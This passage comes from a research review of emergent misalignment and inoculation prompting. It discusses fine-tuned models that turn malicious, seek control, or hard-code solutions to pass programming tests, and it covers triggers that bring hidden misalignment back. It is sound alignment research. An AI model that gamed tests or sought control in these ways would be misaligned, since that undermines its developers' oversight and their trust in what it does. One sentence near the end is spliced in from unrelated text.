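The constant-shift and whole-network accounts may describe the same process. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on random prompts and left the trait's own token out of the loss. A single direction, combined with the final matrix, explained 99.5 per cent of the variation in how much each token's score rose. Once training has produced this direction, a constant shift describes its effects well, but the kernel is still needed to explain how the numbers led to that direction.

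### Doubts about the effect

Researchers have also questioned how robust emergent misalignment is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to cure the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, retraining on risky advice could misalign the model again. Sudden changes in the adapter's direction, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

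The gradient measurements by Rao and colleagues fit the memory view fairly well. Gradients spiked each time the data switched between risky and safe advice, when the answers would suddenly have become more surprising to the model. Gradients were also smaller overall during the safe phases, which the researchers suggest may be because the model resists misalignment. A simpler explanation is that safe answers are closer to what the model already predicts, so the residuals are smaller. Averaging the loss over longer answers could also have made the gradients smaller.

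Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual test of emergent misalignment can confuse misalignment with a loss of ability, and that the rate it measures depends on a handful of questions, the choice of judge and the cut-off scores. They built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For each combination of model and training data, they excluded items from the same subject area as that data.

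The effect held up in this stricter test, which involved fine-tuning eight models on 13 datasets. Matching sets of harmless answers to the same prompts caused almost no misalignment. But models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. Earlier work had also found that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, whereas training on incorrect advice leads to harmful recommendations.

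These differences count against the idea that all harmful datasets produce the same general shift, only in different amounts. The memory view predicts that the content of the training data will affect which new mistakes a model makes. However, the models compared at equal rates differ in base model as well as dataset, and the same shift could have different effects in different base models. Domingues and colleagues also note that researchers have supported each explanation of emergent misalignment using different models, data and training settings, so nobody can yet test the explanations against one another.

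### Forecasts made in advance

Most of the explanations above came after the result, whereas a forecast has to specify an outcome before anyone knows the result. Once we know that fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model malicious, we can easily name a shared key, a positive kernel or a malicious direction that would account for it.

How often a fine-tuned model shows a trait outside the training domain seems fairly easy to predict from how often it shows the trait inside that domain. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared the two rates and found that they fell close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. For models left out of the fit, the line explained a median of 67 per cent of the variance for unsafe behaviour and 94 per cent for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

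A linear memory could produce such a line. Suppose a model shows the trait whenever a score passes a threshold, and the scores vary normally between prompts. If training shifts the score by s inside the domain and by ρs outside it, then

probit(rate inside) = (s − t₁)/σ₁

probit(rate outside) = (ρs − t₂)/σ₂

where t₁ and t₂ are the distances to the threshold before training, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the scores. Both expressions are linear in s, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line with slope ρσ₁/σ₂. In the memory view, ρ depends on key overlap. Under a constant shift, ρ would be 1. The line alone therefore can't separate the two views, but measuring the slope and the key overlap in the same models might. The method also needs the rate inside the domain, which is available only after fine-tuning.

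Forecasts made before any training are much less accurate. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tried to predict the effect of training on data with a hidden preference for pandas. It forecast a rate of 23.2 per cent for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, but the actual rate after fine-tuning was 63.4 per cent. The forecast is still useful as a warning, because searches for suspicious words or meanings in the data found nothing.

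*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test with over 5,000 questions. Each asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a given kind of misbehaviour. A forecaster's score is how often it ranks a case where the misbehaviour increased above one where it didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that read samples of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance.

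A specially built forecaster reached 0.80 on models and datasets that it had not seen before. It combines four signals:

- how often that kind of misbehaviour increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the data push towards it, as judged by an AI agent that reads the dataset
- how strongly the data push towards any kind of misbehaviour
- how often the model misbehaves in that way before fine-tuning

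The forecaster relies mostly on a dataset's strongest push towards any misbehaviour, so the dataset's general character predicts more than its match with a particular failure. This resembles the constant-shift view, although the forecaster uses only the meaning of the text, not the model's internals. The test is limited because it measures misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions and many of the datasets are artificial. When Chen and colleagues used the signals to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions but improved little in open-ended conversations.

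None of the four signals measures surprise, key overlap or gradients. Adding these measurements to the forecaster would directly test the memory and whole-network views. If they improved its forecasts for unseen models and datasets, the views would have predicted broad changes in advance.

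## Does making training data less surprising reduce spillover?

In the Outlandish experiments, rewriting a text so that its keyword was less surprising reduced priming. Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea to behaviour. It adds a prompt during fine-tuning that asks for the unwanted trait in the training answers, then removes it at test time. Suppose the shop's training answers give the right opening hours but are rude. The shop could add "You are rude to customers" to every training example and leave it out once customers use the model, hoping that the model learns the hours but not the rudeness.

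Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in the same month, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since begun to use the method in training Claude, after it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in a production reinforcement learning setting.

### The first experiments

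Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered general questions in English, still often in capitals. A training prompt about capitals had the opposite effect. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the fine-tuned model used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. Adding the Spanish prompt to the Spanish half made the model reliably answer in French.

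They also tried the method on emergent misalignment, using datasets of insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment for all three, though the models kept their narrow habits even without the prompt. In a test of subliminal learning, training on number lists from an owl-loving teacher raised a student's preference for owls from about 10 to 25 per cent. Prompts that mentioned owls prevented this, including one that told the model it hated owls, but a prompt about loving birds did not.

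Wichers and colleagues found similar results in four settings. For example, to stop a model from learning to cheat on programming tests, they added an instruction telling it to hard-code the solution so that it passes. This reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the wanted skill. Prompts that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training gave better protection against learning it.

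Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the training data "less surprising", so fitting the data requires less change to the model's behaviour in general.

### A smaller write or a different key

In a linear memory, an inoculation prompt could reduce spillover by reducing either the size of the write or the key overlap.

Suppose training raises an answer's probability from 10⁻³ to 0.5, which takes a logit increase of 6.9. If a test question's key overlaps the training key by 0.6, the same answer's logit on that question rises by 4.1.

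In the smaller-write explanation, a request for the trait in the prompt makes the answer more probable before training starts. If the request raises that probability to 0.1, training has to raise the answer's logit by only 2.2, and the logit on the test question rises by 1.3. These changes are smaller mostly because training takes fewer steps, since the first step is almost as large as it would be without the request.

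In the different-key explanation, the answer is as surprising as before, so the write is full-sized. But the prompt adds a component to every training key, and a test question without the prompt lacks that component. If this reduces the overlap between the training keys and the test question's key from 0.6 to 0.2, the test question receives 1.4.

The two models would therefore behave almost identically without the prompt. If restoring it returns the overlap to 0.6, the logit rises by 1.3 in the first model and 4.1 in the second, relative to an untrained model with the same prompt. This baseline is essential because a prompt requesting malice may produce it in any model.

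| Test | Smaller write | Different key |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant prompt | No protection | Protection, if the prompt changes the keys |
| Prompt that elicits the trait more strongly | More protection | No extra protection for the same change in keys |
| Wanted skill, tested without the prompt | Learned as usual | Weakened along with the trait |
| Many wordings instead of one | About the same protection | Less protection |
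| Prompt restored at test time | Little more of the trait than in an untrained model | Much more than in an untrained model |

### Irrelevant prompts

The finding by Wichers and colleagues about stronger prompts supports the smaller-write explanation, as do two controls that Tan and colleagues ran on the insecure-code data. A meaningless trigger string gave no protection, and neither did a prompt that closely resembled a successful one but did not mention the flaw in the code.

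Tan and colleagues also changed what a prompt elicits without changing its wording. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in German as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice." The model still answered in Spanish as Bob, so the prompt had kept the German from spreading. When they skipped the first stage and used the same prompt, the model answered in German as Bob too.

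This is probably the best evidence for the smaller write, but the first stage also taught the model to treat Alice and Bob differently, which may have reduced the overlap between their keys. Training with "You are a helpful assistant" did spread German to Bob, but the first stage had not taught the model to separate that prompt from Bob.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, trained the same Qwen model on cruel answers and scored its later answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. Without an added prompt, it scored about 92. A single prompt asking for cruelty reduced this to 1.7, while neutral instructions and random facts left at least 95 per cent of the trait on average. Prompts asking for flattery led to scores between 12 and 84. The lowest of these scores are hard to reconcile with the smaller-write explanation, since a request for flattery presumably does little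 to make cruelty more probable.

A February 2026 replication of seven inoculation set-ups, however, found that irrelevant prompts caused strong suppression in one and moderate suppression in several others, including those on emergent misalignment. They caused none in the set-up with the Spanish answers in capitals. The researchers attribute the suppression to conditional learning, in which a model shows a new behaviour mainly when some feature of the training context is present. They conclude that this explains some but not all of inoculation's apparent success.

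The different-key explanation can also account for both outcomes, because some prompts change the keys more than others. A fact about bananas may barely affect the model's hidden vectors as it answers, whereas an instruction to be cruel affects them at every word. A relevant prompt would then move the write further from ordinary questions as well as making it smaller. That an irrelevant prompt fails to reduce spillover is therefore weaker evidence for the smaller write than it first appears.

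### Does the wanted skill survive?

If inoculation only reduced how much a model learns from unsurprising parts of the data, a prompt that asks for cruelty but doesn't mention capital letters should not stop a model trained on cruel answers in capitals from learning to write in capitals. Grant and colleagues tested this with single prompts under two training recipes, their own and one modelled on that of Tan and colleagues. The table shows how much of each habit remained when the prompt was removed, as a percentage of what the model learned without inoculation.

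| Prompt during training | Cruelty, own recipe | Capitals, own recipe | Cruelty, Tan recipe | Capitals, Tan recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for cruelty | 2 | 2 | 10 | 39 |
| Asks for capitals | 18 | 2 | 79 | 1 |
| Asks for flattery | 55 | 53 | 93 | 101 |
| Neutral instruction | 97 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Random fact | 96 | 101 | 100 | 101 |

Under the first recipe, the cruelty prompt blocked the capitals as thoroughly as the cruelty. This strongly favours the different-key explanation, because the capitals were still surprising and training should have written them at full size. Under the second recipe, the prompt's effect was more selective, which leaves more room for the smaller-write explanation, though the prompt still removed more than half of the capitals.

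Selectivity also depends on which tokens the loss covers. Grant and colleagues repeated the Spanish-and-capitals experiment with translated answers. With the Spanish prompt, 35 per cent of the capitals remained when the loss covered every token, and 92 per cent remained when it covered only the answers. Tan and colleagues' successful result is therefore real, but it doesn't hold for every training setup.

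Varying the prompt's wording is another way to tell the explanations apart. If only the size of the write matters, a bank of prompts should work about as well as its average member. Nine prompts against flattery, each used alone, reduced a score of 94 to between 2 and 14. When Grant and colleagues drew the prompt for each example at random from a bank of three to five, the final scores were between 41 and 80.

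A linear memory with different keys predicts that banks will do worse. Suppose a fraction s of each training key's squared length lies in features that unprompted questions share, and the rest lies in features specific to the prompt's wording. With n unrelated wordings, an example benefits from the shared part of every write but from the specific part of only one write in n. After N equal writes, the output has therefore shifted by an amount proportional to

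N (s + (1 − s)/n) with the prompt

N s without the prompt

Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the learned shift that reaches an unprompted question:

s / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If s is 0.2, this share is 0.20 for one prompt, 0.43 for three and 0.71 for ten. The corresponding scores in the cruelty experiments were 1.7, 31.6 and 75.7. The scores should not match these shares exactly, since a score need not rise in proportion to the shift and the real wordings resemble one another, but the model predicts their order correctly. It also explains why Grant and colleagues couldn't distinguish a bank from its members by the gradient of a single step. The first write affects an unprompted question equally for any n. The difference arises because a bank needs more writes to fit the data.

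Rephrasing should also bring back the wanted skill, and it does. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared methods on a sports task with three models. An ordinary inoculation prompt cut retention of the wanted behaviour from 90 to 19 per cent in Qwen, from 95 to 14 in Gemma and from 50 to 26 in OLMo. Rephrased prompts raised retention to 72, 23 and 45 per cent, but also let more of the unwanted trait through. The paper's own method, which uses newly coined tokens, suppressed the trait while keeping retention at 99 per cent in Qwen and 89 in Gemma. It is therefore possible to suppress the unwanted trait without losing the wanted skill.

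The February replication also found that when the prompt asks for everything the data teach, the model already fits the data, so training has almost nothing left to write. This is the extreme case of the smaller-write explanation. Such a prompt isn't much use for selective learning, because it prevents all learning.

### Restoring the prompt

An August 2026 experiment tested inoculation by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice, with and without training prompts, then asking it 41 questions unrelated to medicine. With no prompt during training, 37.4 per cent of the answers were misaligned. The malicious-assistant prompt reduced this to 3.6 per cent, about the same as before fine-tuning. Training prompts stating irrelevant facts, such as the absence of mosquitoes in Iceland, reduced it to 14.3 per cent, and 2,500 paraphrases of the malicious prompt reduced it to 16.7 per cent.

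The author then restored the prompts, using a smaller set of eight questions. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Prompt during training | Tested without it | Tested with it | Untrained model with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious assistant | 0.0 | 36.8 | 39.7 |
| Irrelevant facts | 0.4 | 22.6 | 0.2 |

The different key clearly explains the second row better. The facts didn't elicit misalignment from the untrained model, so they can't have made the training answers much less surprising. The trait still returned when the facts were put back in the prompt. New factual statements about the Sahara or pianos also brought it back, at rates of 17 to 25 per cent, but an instruction to use complete sentences did not. The write apparently affected any prompt that stated a fact, as we would expect if those prompts have similar keys.

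The untrained model misbehaved just as often as the model in the first row, so the first row is not evidence that hidden misalignment returned. We would expect this result for broad misalignment if fine-tuning made a smaller write.

The result was different for the narrow lesson. The author scored how closely answers to new medical questions resembled the bad advice in the training data, from 0 to 1. The model trained with the malicious prompt scored 0.05 without the prompt and 0.79 with it, compared with 0.77 for ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that training with the prompt wrote the lesson to memory as strongly as ordinary fine-tuning did, but in a form retrieved mainly when the prompt is present. However, some of the resemblance may come from the prompt itself, which could also elicit bad advice from a model without this fine-tuning.

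Researchers have disagreed about how much of the earlier results conditional learning explains. In one online discussion, a researcher described an experiment where a random string worked about as well as a meaningful prompt, and where the model was more misaligned than usual when the prompt was present. Another commenter pointed out that this can't explain why the models of Tan and colleagues still wrote insecure code without the prompt, and guessed that both processes contribute about equally. Key overlap might explain the insecure code, because new coding tasks look so much like the training tasks that their keys may overlap heavily even without the prompt. But the new medical questions in the August experiment also resembled the training data, and the learned behavior disappeared on those questions.

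Tan and colleagues had already found that prompts such as "You are evil" brought misalignment back in their inoculated models. To their surprise, so did "You write secure code", to some extent. A smaller write doesn't explain this, because the prompt asks for the opposite of the training behaviour. The prompt's key may be closer to the training keys because it mentions writing code.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar insensitivity to meaning. Its models were trained with system prompts that used a special token to describe a "quarantine" environment. Restoring this cue raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in training and from 0.17 to 0.37 on others. Without fine-tuning, the cue did not cause this rise. Negated versions of the prompt often raised misalignment too, though not consistently. The edited models made the same kind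 of mistake when they named Syria even after "is not a citizen of", and key overlap can explain both results.

*Conditional misalignment* says a model can lower its training loss by changing its general tendencies or by learning tendencies tied to a context, and that inoculation may reduce the first without removing the second. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4 per cent of the time when the exact training prompt was restored. This fell to 3.1 per cent when the training data included reasoning traces, which the paper suggests act as a further inoculation. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the old prompt as a learned trigger and trains the model to answer with the prompt as it would without it.

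### Surprise and gradients under inoculation

Grant and colleagues also measured whether inoculation makes the data less surprising. Before training, the average loss on the cruel answers was 3.70 nats per token. Prompts asking for cruelty lowered it to 3.36, and neutral prompts raised it slightly, to 3.83. The direction supports Tan and colleagues' hypothesis, but the change seems too small to explain the protection. A drop from 3.70 to 3.36 nats raises a typical token's probability from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent, which barely reduces the residual. The loss could have fallen much more on the few words that make an answer cruel, but Grant and colleagues leave that question for later work.

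They next measured the direction of the error, meaning how gradient descent on each answer would move the hidden vectors in a middle layer, and compared it with a direction that separates cruel answers from ordinary ones. The average cosine between the two was 0.0122 without a prompt, 0.0145 with neutral prompts and 0.0023 with prompts asking for cruelty. The push towards cruelty was therefore about 81% smaller with the cruelty prompts than without a prompt, as we would expect if those prompts make the write smaller.

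But that push doesn't seem to be what makes inoculation work. When Grant and colleagues removed this component of the gradient throughout one pass of training, a model trained without inoculation still scored 89.6 for evil, compared with 90.0 normally, and an inoculated model scored 1.1 instead of 1.2. The rest of the gradient must be enough to teach the trait, and inoculation must change that part too.

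Average surprise does not reliably predict spillover. Preventative steering adds a vector for the trait to the model's hidden vectors during training and removes it afterwards. At the strength used in the main experiments, it raised the loss to 3.97 nats but reduced the evil score to about 33. A random vector of the same length raised the loss almost as much, to 3.94, but left 98 per cent of the trait. In memory terms, the trait vector already supplies more of the trait than the training answers need, so the error points away from the trait even though the total error is larger.

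To measure how much the smaller write and the different key each contribute, an experiment would need to record the residuals on the words that express the trait and the overlap between the keys of prompted training examples and those of unprompted test questions. It would also need to track both throughout training, because one step isn't enough to tell how many writes the model will need.
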